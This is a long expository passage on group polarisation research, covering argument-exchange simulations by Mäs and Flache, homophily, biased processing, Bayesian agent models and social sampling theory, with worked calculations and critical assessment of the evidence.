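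Suppose that one member of a camp knows an argument and another does not, and that each would move halfway towards the other's level of support for it. The member who doesn't know it starts at zero, accepts the whole pull and rises to 0.17. The member who knows it starts at 0.33, accepts only two-thirds of the pull and falls to 0.22. Their combined support grows from 0.33 to 0.39. Support for the other side's argument doesn't grow in this way, because everybody in the camp already knows the same one, so the balance moves further towards the camp's own side.

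In the refit, stubbornness is a property of single arguments, not of people with extreme overall views. As in persuasive arguments theory, the shift also depends on the unshared arguments being the ones that favour the camp's own side. The refit is therefore a less independent rival to the argument model than it first appears.

Even if the mechanisms were fully separate, the fit could not show which one was at work, because both produce the same rise and fall in the average opinion. Telling them apart requires groups for which they predict different results. If members know exactly the same arguments but hold opinions of different strength, stubborn extremists can still shift the mean, while exchanging arguments adds nothing new. The four friends, who agreed for different reasons, provide the opposite test, because new arguments can move them but stubbornness cannot if each person has a single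 opinion.

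## Can exchanging arguments carry a group beyond its starting opinions?

Three members of a town council are discussing a new swimming pool. Each knows two arguments for it that the other two have not heard, and all three know the same argument against it. Suppose that a person's opinion is the average of the arguments they know, counting each argument in favour as +1 and each argument against as -1:

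opinion = (arguments for − arguments against) ÷ arguments known

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member before the discussion | 2 | 1 | (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Each member after hearing everything | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1) ÷ 7 = 0.71 |

All three members end up much keener than any of them was at the start. An averaging model would leave them at 0.33, whatever weights they gave each other. Argument exchange can therefore explain how a group moves outside its initial range of opinions, which unequal influence cannot.

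The four friends' opinions were the number of arguments for minus the number against. This formula also divides by the number of arguments, which keeps opinions between -1 and +1 but makes it an averaging formula of the kind that Hinsz and Davis's results contradicted.

### Mäs and Flache's model

Mäs and Flache, the sociologists whose experiment Turner and Smaldino tried to reproduce, used this formula in an agent-based model of persuasive arguments theory. Their aim was to explain bi-polarisation without assuming that people try to differ from those they dislike. In the model that Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, describe, there is a fixed stock of equally persuasive arguments for and against a position. Each agent can keep only a few of them in mind, and ranks those by how recently it heard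 them. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. The computer picks an agent at random to be the listener.
2. It picks a speaker, favouring agents whose opinions are similar to the listener's.
3. The speaker passes on one of its own arguments, chosen at random.
4. This becomes the listener's most recent argument. If it is new to the listener, the listener forgets its oldest one.

For example, a listener with four arguments in favour and two against has an opinion of 0.33. If it hears a new argument in favour and forgets one against, its opinion rises to 0.67. If it forgets one in favour instead, its opinion stays the same. Hearing a familiar argument doesn't change its opinion either, but the listener will remember that argument for longer.

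The choice of speaker depends on homophily, the tendency to interact more with similar people. Two agents' similarity is 1 minus half the distance between their opinions, so it is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. An agent's chance of becoming the speaker is proportional to:

similarity^h

Here h is the strength of homophily. When h is 0, everyone is equally likely to speak. If a listener at 0.33 can hear either someone at 0.33 or someone at -0.33, the one at 0.33 speaks 60% of the time when h is 1, 77% when h is 3, and 96% when h is 8.

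With any homophily, agents at opposite ends of the scale never talk to each other. The process can therefore stop only when all agents share the same arguments, or when they form two camps at opposite ends and the members of each camp share the same arguments.

In one demonstration, Mäs and Flache set h to 9 and gave each of 100 agents five arguments for and five against, drawn at random from 30 on each side, so every opinion began at exactly 0. After about 10,000 exchanges, opinions were spread roughly evenly over the scale. After 15,000 there were two clusters, and after 30,000 the population had split almost completely into two camps of about equal size, at -1 and +1. Models in which people respond only to one another's opinions predict no movement from this start, because all the opinions are the same. The mean stayed near neutral, so this was bi-polarisation with little or no choice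 shift.

### How much homophily does a split need?

To find out how selective agents must be, Mäs and Flache simulated groups of 20, about the size of a school class. Each agent kept six arguments in mind, drawn from 20 for and 20 against, and the initial opinions covered the whole scale. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each whole-number value of h from 0 to 8.

When homophily (h) was 0, 1 or 2, every group ended in agreement. At 3, one group out of 500 split. Above 3, splits became more common and formed faster as homophily increased. A split that forms slowly is more likely to fail because each exchange with the other side can bring in a counter-argument, which then spreads among agents who had almost stopped hearing any. Groups also split more easily when agents kept fewer arguments in mind, since they forgot counter-arguments sooner.

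Proietti and Chiarella, in *Measuring bi-polarization with argument graphs* (2021), describe the model as needing only a relatively small degree of homophily to produce polarisation. That description is hard to reconcile with the simulations. At a homophily strength of 3, an agent at +1 is eight times as likely to listen to a given agent at +1 as to a given neutral one, yet 499 of 500 groups still reached agreement. Mäs and Flache themselves doubt that Americans choose their company selectively enough for the model to explain their growing divisions over abortion or the war in Iraq.

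### When do like-minded groups polarise?

Mäs and Flache explain both group polarisation and bi-polarisation by the exchange of arguments. A like-minded group moves further in the direction it already leans, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. In a mixed population with strong homophily, people mostly talk to others on their own side, so each side acts as a like-minded group and the two move in opposite directions.

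However, a short calculation shows that like-minded agents don't always become more extreme by exchanging arguments. Suppose that everybody in a group knows four arguments for and two against, drawn at random from 20 on each side, and that a listener is equally likely to forget any of its six. It hears an argument for two-thirds of the time, but two-thirds of the time it also forgets one:

more favourable: 2/3 (hears one for) × 16/20 (it is new) × 1/3 (forgets one against) = 17.8%

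less favourable: 1/3 (hears one against) × 18/20 (it is new) × 2/3 (forgets one for) = 20.0%

The first exchange is slightly more likely to moderate the listener's opinion than to make it more extreme, because the listener already knows more of the arguments on the popular side.

Perfect memory doesn't remove the problem. If three such agents pooled everything they knew, each would have on average about 9.8 arguments for and 5.4 against, and their opinion would fall from 0.33 to about 0.29. The council became keener because its unshared arguments were more one-sided than its members' opinions. Each councillor knew two arguments for and one against, but all six unshared arguments were in favour.

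The result also depends on how people turn arguments into opinions. If the three agents formed their opinions by subtracting the number of arguments against from the number for, as the four friends did, pooling would raise those opinions from 2 to about 4.3. Experimenters therefore need to know whether a fifth good argument on one side still makes people more extreme when they have also heard a third argument on the other side.

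A simulated population can nevertheless split without a one-sided stock of arguments. Chance exchanges first spread the agents' opinions out, and some agents can drift to the ends of the scale. When homophily is strong, they rarely come back, because an agent that has arguments for only one side and listens only to others in the same position cannot hear the other side.

### An experiment with two imaginary towns

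Mäs and Flache tested their theory on groups of eight in a computer laboratory at the University of Groningen. Participants imagined discussing where to build a leisure centre, which could go in town A, town B or anywhere in between. Four members of each group received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other four received the reverse. Within each camp, everyone had the same argument for the other town, but their arguments for their own town differed. There were six arguments for each town, so a camp whose members shared all their arguments would have the same balance as the council.

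Each person had seven exchanges, one with every other member. The first three were with their own camp and the last four with the other camp, although participants didn't know this. In one condition they saw only each other's opinions, in another they sent each other only arguments, and in a third they did both. The arguments they received stayed on the screen, so nobody could forget any.

This order of partners separates the theories. The numbers in the table are the average change per exchange in a measure of how divided the eight people were:

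| | With own camp | With other camp |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging predicts | No change | Camps converge |
| Movement away from dissimilar people predicts | No change | Camps move apart |
| Argument exchange predicts | Camps move apart | Camps converge |
| Result with opinions only | -0.21 (not significant) | -1.01 |
| Result with arguments only | +1.71 | -2.75 |
| Result with opinions and arguments | +1.91 | -2.74 |

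The camps moved apart only when people could send arguments, and seeing opinions as well made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Myers's finding that people shift after merely seeing other people's answers, but the topics differed. Myers used choice dilemmas, where people may admire boldness or caution. Wanting a leisure centre further east is unlikely to earn admiration, so social comparison may have had little effect.

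The evidence is weaker than the clear pattern suggests. Mäs and Flache ran 18 sessions but excluded six because more than one participant in each began by leaning towards the town with fewer arguments. The model assumes that people give every argument equal weight, which these participants evidently didn't. The remaining 96 participants made up only four groups per condition. The analysis also treated each group's eight successive measurements as separate observations, which probably overstates how certain the results are.

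The experimenters also chose everyone's partners and made the unshared arguments one-sided. The experiment is good evidence that people become more extreme under these conditions, but it does not show how often the conditions occur in real groups. Turner and Smaldino's refit showed that stubbornness about single arguments can reproduce the same average opinions about equally well.

### Do people ignore or oppose distant opinions?

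Before Mäs and Flache, modellers usually kept simulated populations divided in one of two ways. One was the bounded confidence model, in which people are influenced only by opinions close to their own. Suppose five people hold opinions of -1, -0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1, and ignore any opinion more than 0.4 from their own. The bottom two settle at -0.9, the top two at 0.9, and the person in the middle stays at 0. The group remains divided, but its most extreme members have become more moderate and the camps are no further apart than before.

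Bounded confidence can thus explain why disagreement lasts but not why it grows, so *Opinion Dynamics* lists it among the causes of fragmentation rather than polarisation. Even the disagreement it sustains is fragile. When Mäs and Flache gave agents a 1% chance of being open to someone outside their limit, the clusters still formed but then slowly merged.

The other approach is negative influence, in which people move away from those they dislike or strongly disagree with. This readily produces two camps that grow more extreme, and many models depend on it. The evidence that people behave this way is much weaker.

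An experiment by Mazen and Leventhal seemed to show that people move away from the opinions of those unlike them. Expectant mothers heard someone recommend breastfeeding, and became more favourable to it if the speaker's skin colour was similar to theirs and less favourable if it was not. But the second measurement came a week later, and Mäs and Flache point out that all the mothers might have become less favourable during that week, with the similar speakers only offsetting the decline. Other experimenters showed people the opinions of outsiders together with those of more extreme members of their own group. Participants who became more extreme may have been moving towards their own group rather than away from the outsiders.

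In the leisure centre experiment, the camps converged when they met, but this is weaker evidence against negative influence than it seems. Mäs and Flache describe a rule under which people repel each other if they are more than half of the scale apart. The initial arguments should have put the camps only a third of the scale apart, too close for repulsion under that rule, although Mäs and Flache report that their simulation of negative influence did drive the camps apart. The actual camps started further apart than planned, but the experiment was not designed as a general test of negative influence.

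Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested it more directly. In their first experiment, 89 students rated their opinions on various issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on an issue, said how much they thought they would like that person, and gave their own opinion again. Across 617 observations, each extra 10 points of disagreement moved people about 3 points further towards the other person on average. They did not begin to move away at any distance.

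People who already agreed with the other person moved away slightly, by about 4 points. Random changes of mind would produce the same pattern, since someone who starts at the other person's position can only move away from it. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the movement towards distant opinions.

A second experiment, with 100 participants, was designed to make people dislike their partners. In one treatment, people could learn that their partner had betrayed them in a game or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% of people in this treatment moved away from it, which was not significantly different from the 7.4% in the control treatment.

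However, the dislike was mild. Average liking fell from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 was neutral, and only about a quarter of the ratings in the dislike treatment were below neutral. Takács and colleagues also avoided any mention of groups. Their results therefore make it unlikely that strangers routinely repel each other just by disagreeing, but they provide little evidence about supporters of rival parties who already detest each other.

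Mäs and Flache suggest that researchers could distinguish argument exchange from negative influence by reusing the order of meetings from Mäs and Flache's own study. If people talk to similar others first and opponents later, argument exchange should divide them and then bring them together, while negative influence should do the opposite. A useful test would start with people who disagree strongly and know which side their partners are on.

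### When some arguments are stronger

Mäs and Flache treated all arguments as equally persuasive. Carlo Proietti and Davide Chiarella instead made an argument's strength depend on the other arguments that support or attack it. For instance, the pro-vaccination argument that herd immunity has eliminated other diseases attacks the objection that herd immunity is impossible.

In Proietti and Chiarella's early simulations, described in *Measuring bi-polarization with argument graphs*, changing the structure of the argument graph while keeping the number of arguments equal had no significant effect on how often groups split or on the size of the camps. Their 2023 paper, *The Role of Argument Strength and Informational Biases in Polarization and Bi-Polarization*, reported a measurable effect of argument strength. They give details in a chapter of *Logical Reasoning in Social Settings*, edited by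 Piazza, Tesi and Vigiani (2025). They simulated 20 agents with strong homophily and 20 arguments on each side. When the arguments in favour were stronger and each agent kept eight arguments in mind, the favourable camp averaged 11.56 members after a split instead of 10. When the group reached agreement, stronger arguments did not significantly shift its opinion.

Even this modest advantage depended on how they calculated strength. Their original formula lets an agent benefit from a rebuttal without knowing the objection it answers. They then tried a version that counts an argument only if the agent knows the arguments connecting it to the issue. With another set of arguments that still favoured the positive side overall, the favourable camp averaged about 10.8 members under the old formula and about 7.4 under the new one. This made it the minority, because its strength lay in arguments that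 many agents could not use.

This is a plausible problem for real discussions, where a reply to an objection nobody has raised may not persuade anyone. But neither version is based on observing how people judge arguments, so we cannot yet say which is more realistic. Other models link arguments to opinions in different ways. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, simulated debates with logical constraints and found that agents' strategies for choosing arguments affect how far they polarise. In *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2021), the same belief can bear on several political issues, which can align agents' opinions across them.

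### When people favour arguments they agree with

In the models described so far, agents accept an argument regardless of which side it supports. People tend to find arguments for their own side more persuasive, which psychologists call biased processing. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) measured this tendency in an online survey experiment and added it to an argument-exchange model.

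The participants, 1,078 people in Germany, gave their attitudes to six ways of generating electricity. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of them, such as coal or onshore wind, rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their attitudes again. Supporters and opponents of the technology both mostly rated the arguments for their own side as more persuasive, and the difference in ratings was largest among people with extreme attitudes.

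In the model, there are four arguments on each side. An agent's opinion is the number it accepts for the technology minus the number it accepts against, so it runs from -4 to +4. When an agent with opinion o meets an argument for the technology that it does not currently accept, the probability that it accepts the argument is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βo))

The strength of the bias is β. For an argument against, the sign of o is reversed. Banisch and Shamon calculated how far an agent's opinion should move, on average, after it has read a balanced set of arguments:

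expected change = 2 tanh(βo ÷ 2) − o ÷ 2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. The table applies the formula to a mild supporter with an opinion of +2:

| Strength of bias (β) | Accepts a new argument for | Accepts a new argument against | Expected change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | -1.00 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | -0.24 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | -0.08 |
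| 0.8 | 83% | 17% | +0.33 |

Without bias, the supporter becomes more moderate, because they already accept most of the arguments in favour and have more to learn from the other side. A strong enough bias makes them more extreme instead. For people close to neutral, this happens above a β of 0.5, and the threshold is slightly higher for people with stronger opinions. This could explain why Charles Lord and colleagues found in 1979 that people became more extreme after reading balanced evidence, while several later studies did not. The participants may have been biased in all of these studies, but not always strongly enough to become more extreme.

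A β of about 0.5 best fitted the changes in attitude overall, with values of about 0.3 for gas and biomass and about 0.6 for coal, solar power and both kinds of wind power. A model with this bias fitted significantly better than one without it.

A simpler explanation for much of this fit, though, is that many people may not have changed their minds. The formula predicts no change at an opinion of +2 if β is about 0.55, and at +1 if β is about 0.51. Someone who ignored all 14 arguments would therefore appear moderately biased. The persuasiveness ratings are more direct evidence of bias, but they don't show how often people accepted the arguments they rated highly.

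### Biased groups

A little bias makes simulated groups agree faster and on more extreme opinions. Banisch and Shamon gave 100 agents random sets of arguments and paired them at random, without homophily. With no bias, the agents took about 5,000 rounds on average to agree, and often settled on a moderate opinion. When β, the strength of the bias, was 0.25 or more, they took fewer than 500. Once β exceeded about 0.1, they almost always agreed on one extreme or the other.

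Bias can produce a choice shift in a like-minded group where ordinary argument exchange may not. In the unbiased version, any argument is as likely to gain a believer as to lose one at each exchange, so the expected choice shift is zero. With bias, members who lean in favour accept supporting arguments more readily than opposing ones. The simulated groups began near neutral and were equally likely to end at either extreme, but a group with a clear initial leaning should usually move further in that direction. Even 500 rounds is a long discussion, in which each agent hears about 250 arguments, so we should expect only the beginning of this process in a one-hour meeting.

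Once β reached 0.5, some groups split temporarily into two camps, one at each extreme, and above 0.8 every group did. The split lasted for hundreds of rounds at 0.8 and for thousands when β exceeded 1. It ended when one side gained a majority by chance and absorbed the other.

Homophily made these splits possible at lower levels of bias. Preventing agents at +4 and -4 from talking to each other was enough to do this, and it also made a complete split permanent. When agents ignored anyone four or more points away, an unbiased group still reached a moderate consensus, but a small bias made a split the most likely result. Mäs and Flache may therefore have overestimated how selective people need to be about whom they talk to for a group to split.

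Proietti and Chiarella seem to disagree with Banisch and Shamon about whether bias alone can divide a group. In their simulations without homophily, only very strong bias split a group. Even when speakers had a 90% chance of choosing an argument for their own side, and listeners had a 90% chance of rejecting an opposing argument, only 12% of groups ended in a split. Usually two camps began to form, and then one won over the other.

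Much of the disagreement between the two studies arises because Banisch and Shamon counted every group that was divided at any time during the simulation, whereas Proietti and Chiarella counted only those still divided at the end. According to both studies, bias without homophily tends to divide a group temporarily and then move everyone to the same extreme.

Proietti and Chiarella's 2025 chapter adds propaganda from outside the group. In some exchanges, an agent heard an outside source that supported its current opinion instead of another member. With the same strong bias, 12% of groups ended in a split without propaganda, 24% when it made up 5% of exchanges, 61% at 15%, and 97% at 33%. (The chapter prints the lowest rate as 0.05%, but the other settings suggest this means a probability of 0.05.) Without bias, about 21% of groups split at the lowest rate of propaganda. None split at the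 higher rates, where the whole group moved to one side.

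## Would rational groups also become more extreme?

People who judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion can drive each other to an extreme. But people who judge every argument correctly can also become more extreme by talking, and sometimes they should. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person learns from evidence, shows why:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

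The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone with no idea either way has odds of 1 to 1.

Suppose three people are advising the engineer who might leave a safe job, and want to know whether the small company is sound. One has talked to a supplier, one has seen the order book and one has worked with the founder. Each has learned something that is twice as likely if the company is sound as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, each therefore reaches odds of 2 to 1 and is 67% sure. When they share what they know, the odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and all three should be 89% sure. An averaging model would leave them at 67%, because it combines their opinions and not the evidence behind them.

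If all three had instead read the same newspaper article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and talking should change nothing. The table adds a group in which one adviser has learned something that is half as likely if the company is sound:

| Evidence the three advisers hold | Beliefs before | Mean before | Belief after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different favourable pieces | 67%, 67%, 67% | 67% | 89% |
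| Two favourable pieces and one unfavourable | 67%, 67%, 33% | 56% | 67% |
| The same favourable piece | 67%, 67%, 67% | 67% | 67% |

The advisers can't predict the shift. Before the conversation, someone who is 67% sure has a 33% chance of ending at 89%, a 44% chance of staying at 67% and a 22% chance of falling to 33%. These outcomes average out at 67%, as they must, since a person who expected to become surer should already be surer. But an experimenter who has seen all three private answers can predict which way the group will move.

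This also helps fill a gap in persuasive arguments theory, which depends on the unshared arguments favouring one side but offers little explanation of why they would. Hahn (2023) argues in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* that on factual questions the facts themselves make the evidence lopsided. If a bear is vandalising a neighbourhood, residents are more likely to come across strong evidence of a bear than equally strong evidence of a disgruntled neighbour. In the advisers' case, if the company is sound, each new piece of evidence has a two-thirds chance of being favourable, so there is a 74% chance that at least two of the three pieces will be favourable.

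### A simulated world that supplies the evidence

Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, turned this reasoning into a simulation framework called NormAN. Mäs and Flache had stipulated their stock of arguments, whereas NormAN draws arguments from a simulated world. The modeller describes that world with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts make others more or less likely. In one such network, a patient may have lung cancer, and the evidence includes whether the patient smokes and what an X-ray shows. The computer first settles whether the patient has cancer, then draws each piece of evidence with the probability that follows from the network. The same network can produce many worlds, some where the evidence mostly points to cancer and others where it mostly points away from it.

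The agents know the network, so they disagree only when they have different evidence. They recognise evidence they have already heard and never count it twice. At each step, an agent may collect a piece of evidence from the world and may pass one piece to the agents it is connected to. The modeller decides whether the agent picks that piece at random, usually picks the latest one it heard, or picks the one that best supports its current position.

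For their case study of group polarisation, Assaad and colleagues used a network with nine pieces of evidence. When true, three support the claim, three count equally strongly against it, and three are irrelevant. Each agent started with a belief of 50%, received one piece of evidence and shared evidence at random for 25 steps. Agents spoke only if their belief was above 75% or below 25%. The strongest single piece raises an agent's belief to 82%, but the weakest relevant piece raises it only to 66%, so some agents were silent at first.

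Across 800 simulated groups of 10 to 500 agents, the mean belief usually moved further in the direction it already leaned. The shift was sharper in larger groups, and weaker when agents had few contacts and evidence spread slowly. Assaad and colleagues attribute the effect of size to how quickly evidence enters the discussion. Larger groups also have more evidence to discuss. If each agent draws one of nine pieces at random, ten agents will hold about six different pieces between them on average, while fifty will almost always hold all nine.

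Some groups did not shift further in their initial direction. This can happen when several agents start with the same piece of evidence. Suppose that three agents hold the same favourable piece, with odds of 2 to 1, and two others hold different unfavourable pieces of equal strength. Their mean belief is 53%, so the group leans in favour. But together they have one piece of evidence for the claim and two against, so after pooling them, rational agents should all be at 33%, which reverses the group's initial leaning.

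The shift also appeared with the lung cancer network, where agents started from the 5.5% of patients who have the disease. Assaad and colleagues measured a group's leaning from that figure and not from 50%. For example, if three agents each had a different piece of 2-to-1 evidence for cancer, each would begin the discussion at about 10% and end at about 32%. They would have moved further from 5.5%, but an experimenter who took 50% as neutral would say that they had become less extreme.

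In other runs, 50 agents who could all hear one another reached agreement if they shared evidence at random, but not if each shared only its best evidence. Agents on each side kept repeating their strongest argument and never shared weaker ones that might have changed some minds. Assaad and Hahn develop this result further in *Rational Polarization*. In a related result from *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), agents with limited cognitive resources tended to split into subgroups. These results concern lasting disagreement and bi-polarisation, not choice shift.

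### When agents also judge each other

In an older simulation program called Laputa, agents have to decide how far to trust one another. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes trust as an agent's estimate of how likely a source is to be right. A message in favour of the claim multiplies the listener's odds by:

trust ÷ (1 − trust)

If an agent is 80% sure and hears support from two sources that it trusts at 70% and 90%, its odds rise from 4:1 to about 84:1 (4 × 2.33 × 9), and it becomes 99% sure. The messages also increase the agent's trust in trusted sources that support its existing belief and reduce its trust in those that contradict it.

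Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members leaned slightly towards a claim and trusted one another. On average, members had to be about 75% sure of the claim before they would argue for it. After ten rounds, almost everyone was close to certain. The most confident members spoke first and persuaded others, who then became confident enough to speak. Olsson also looked more closely at two agents and found that their trust in each other grew along with their confidence, so later messages had more effect than earlier ones.

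The outcome changed when trust did not match behaviour. An agent that expects a source to be wrong more often than right treats its arguments as evidence for the opposite side. The table shows what typically happened to groups whose members all began on the same side:

| | Members trust each other | Members distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| They argue for what they believe | The whole group becomes more extreme | The group divides into two camps |
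| They argue for what they don't believe | The group divides into two camps | The whole group becomes more extreme |

The evidence for the two camps is partly informal. The program's statistics combined all the groups, so Olsson relied on looking at individual groups that the program displayed.

Olsson, in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, credits Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) with showing that the polarisation is very robust in Laputa, meaning that it does not depend on a lucky choice of settings. Olsson concludes that even ideally rational people will predictably polarise. But these groups are not a good model of ideal reasoning, because they received no evidence from the world during the discussion and would have become just as certain of the opposite claim if they had first leaned the other way.

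The trouble comes from assuming, to keep the calculation manageable, that agents treat every message as independent evidence. After a few rounds the messages are no longer independent, because what one agent argues depends on what it heard from the others. Olsson suggests reading each message as a new argument, so that no agent is persuaded twice by the same one. But the group would then need a steady supply of new arguments, nearly all for the side it already favours, and nothing in the model would produce them.

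Hahn, who calls such agents naive Bayesians, examined how they behave when evidence keeps arriving from the world. Groups that communicated usually stayed more cautious than an ideal observer who had seen all the evidence, but came closer to that observer's belief than agents who worked alone. Occasionally they became more extreme than the evidence justified. Three reports of a bear are stronger evidence if three people saw it than if they are repeating one person's story, but someone in a large network often cannot tell which happened.

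### Better information and bolder choices

Economists have reached similar conclusions with algebra. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, consider people who each have a noisy reading of some unknown quantity, which they initially expect to be 0. A single reading is unreliable, so a sensible person stays close to 0. If their initial expectation is worth as much as four readings, the best estimate is:

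estimate = sum of the readings ÷ (4 + number of readings)

Three people with readings of 0, 1 and 2 should separately estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If they pool their readings, they should estimate 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43, which is higher than any of their separate estimates. Juries that award more than any member first proposed may therefore be acting rationally, provided that the jurors had different information.

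Choices can shift in the same way as estimates. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, gives the example of dividing money between a safe investment and a risky one. Cautious people who only suspect that the risky investment is better will put little into it, but if they discover that they all have independent reasons to think so, they should invest more. For an even-money bet, the Kelly rule, a standard formula for making wealth grow over repeated bets, recommends staking a share of one's money equal to twice the probability of winning minus 1. Three people who are each 67% sure of winning should each stake 33% if they bet separately. If pooling their evidence makes them 89% sure, they should stake 78%, which is a large risky shift without any change in their attitudes to risk.

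Sobel also shows that the right outcome depends on the problem. When people guess how many balls are in an urn and their errors are symmetrical, the group's guess should normally stay within the range of its members' guesses. But if each juror knows only a minimum for the damage a plaintiff suffered, only the highest minimum matters, and the jury should end up close to its most extreme member.

*Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives conditions under which rational groups' choices vary more than those of individuals with the same preferences. This happens because better-informed people have reason to respond more strongly to what they know. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, the standard deviation of estimates across cases would be about 0.22 for individuals and 0.33 for groups of three. The groups' estimates would be more extreme, but also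 more accurate on average.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that most real polarisation is so benign. They suggest that people are often "Credulous Bayesians", who treat what others tell them as independent and unbiased when it is not. The table applies their formulas to groups whose members all have the same reading of 1 from a single source but think their readings are separate. The correct estimate is 0.20 for any size of group.

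| Group size | Group's estimate | Actual average squared error | Average squared error members expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Glaeser and Sunstein prove that credulity, the failure to allow for shared sources, always makes beliefs more extreme and less accurate. As a group grows, it becomes more extreme and more confident. It also becomes less accurate, but only if people are credulous enough and share enough of their errors.

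Their main example is an experiment in Colorado, where liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each side became more extreme, although participants had followed the same public debates for years and had little new to tell one another. This makes credulity a plausible explanation, but a record of which arguments each participant already knew would be stronger evidence. Glaeser and Sunstein also point to the experiments in which people shifted after seeing only others' answers. Those shifts are harder to interpret, because a person's answer is evidence if that person might know something others don't.

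Problems with a demonstrably correct answer provide a clearer case. A conjunction error is the belief that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Kerr and colleagues reported that groups made this error more often than individuals when most individuals made it, and less often when most did not. Nobody can have good evidence for such a belief, so the groups that made the error more often were amplifying a mistake.

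### How to tell a rational shift from a biased one

Three people whose confidence rises from 67% to 89% may have pooled three separate pieces of evidence, counted one piece three times, or competed to look bold. The shift is the same in each case, so it does not by itself show that the group was biased or that its members were conforming. Sobel proves a stronger result, that almost any group decision is consistent with almost any set of individual recommendations if we know nothing about how the members' information is related.

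Experimenters can help distinguish rational groups from credulous ones by giving all members the same information and telling them so. A rational group should not shift, but a credulous one may. Experimenters can also use questions with known answers. Pooling independent evidence should make groups more accurate on average, while counting the same evidence twice should make them overconfident and may make them less accurate.

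The classic experiments come close to the first test, since everyone in a group read the same description of the engineer's dilemma. Sobel notes that people still react differently to the same information, and treats their different interpretations as different pieces of information. This is reasonable if the interpretations reflect experience, such as having worked for a company that failed, but less convincing if they reflect temperament, because a colleague's natural daring is not evidence about the company.

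### Questions of value and taste

A more basic objection is that many of the classic questions have no true answer for a group to pool evidence about. In a choice dilemma, people judge what odds would justify the risk, not how likely the company is to succeed, and their answers depend on how much they value security, money and independence. Sobel's model assumes that everyone in the group has the same preferences, so it cannot show what people who value these things differently should decide.

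Hahn accepts that opinions about value are not true or false, so the facts cannot tilt the arguments about them towards one side. But Hahn argues that most of the account still applies. People still find some arguments about values more persuasive than others and give some sources more weight, and a group's initial opinions are unlikely to be perfectly balanced. Ordinary people also don't seem to separate beliefs from opinions very sharply, so they may revise both in the same way.

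This is a good defence of the model as a description of how people change their minds, but it does not show that they are right to do so, because more confidence cannot mean more accuracy when there is no fact to be right about. The case for rationality is better where a question of value has a factual part. Whether the engineer should move depends partly on how hard it would be to find another job if the company failed, and several advisers may have separate knowledge of that. Discussion could then rationally change the odds they would require, even if their values stayed the same.

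A factual part is much harder to find in some of the other questions on which groups have polarised. Glaeser and Sunstein mention experiments in which participants judged the attractiveness of people shown in slides, and discussion made their judgements more extreme. Everyone could see the same slides, so it is hard to think of any independent evidence they could have pooled.

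## Can norms and group identity produce the shift?

Group members with no evidence to share still learn where the others stand, whether the others approve of them, and who seems to be on their side. Social comparison theory and self-categorisation theory attribute shifts to this kind of knowledge. Modellers have turned both theories into simulation rules and added a third idea, that people grow surer of opinions that earn approval.

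### Saying less than one thinks

Brown, Lewandowsky and Huang (2022), in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, assume that people want to express what they really think but don't want to stand out, and that these two wishes often conflict. In their social sampling theory, each person has a private attitude, infers the local norm from what a few contacts say, and expresses the best available compromise between the two.

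The theory represents both the private attitude and the norm as distributions, meaning that each covers a range of positions. A narrow private distribution is a firm conviction, and a narrow norm means that the neighbours agree closely. A statement has a cost in each distribution, which depends on how far from the middle it falls:

cost = e^(γ(H − 0.5))

H is the share of the distribution that lies between its median and the statement, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The steepness, γ, is usually 20. At that value, the penalty is less than 0.01 for a statement with an H of 0.25, but 0.37 for one with an H of 0.45. People can therefore move some way from the median with almost no penalty.

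Brown and colleagues illustrate this with Alison, whose private attitude has a median of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 1 (right-wing). Alison's neighbours express views around 0.75. The table applies the formula to three things Alison could say, giving the two costs equal weight:

| Alison expresses | Cost of being untrue to herself | Cost of standing out | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
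| 0.30, her private attitude | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 0.48, a compromise | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.75, the local norm | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Alison therefore says 0.48. If the neighbours agreed more closely, still around 0.75, she would move further towards them. But if she cared less about standing out, giving it a weight of 0.3, she would at first move towards the neighbours as their agreement grew, and then go back to 0.3. Once the norm is narrow enough, a small move towards them still leaves her an outsider, so she gains nothing by making it.

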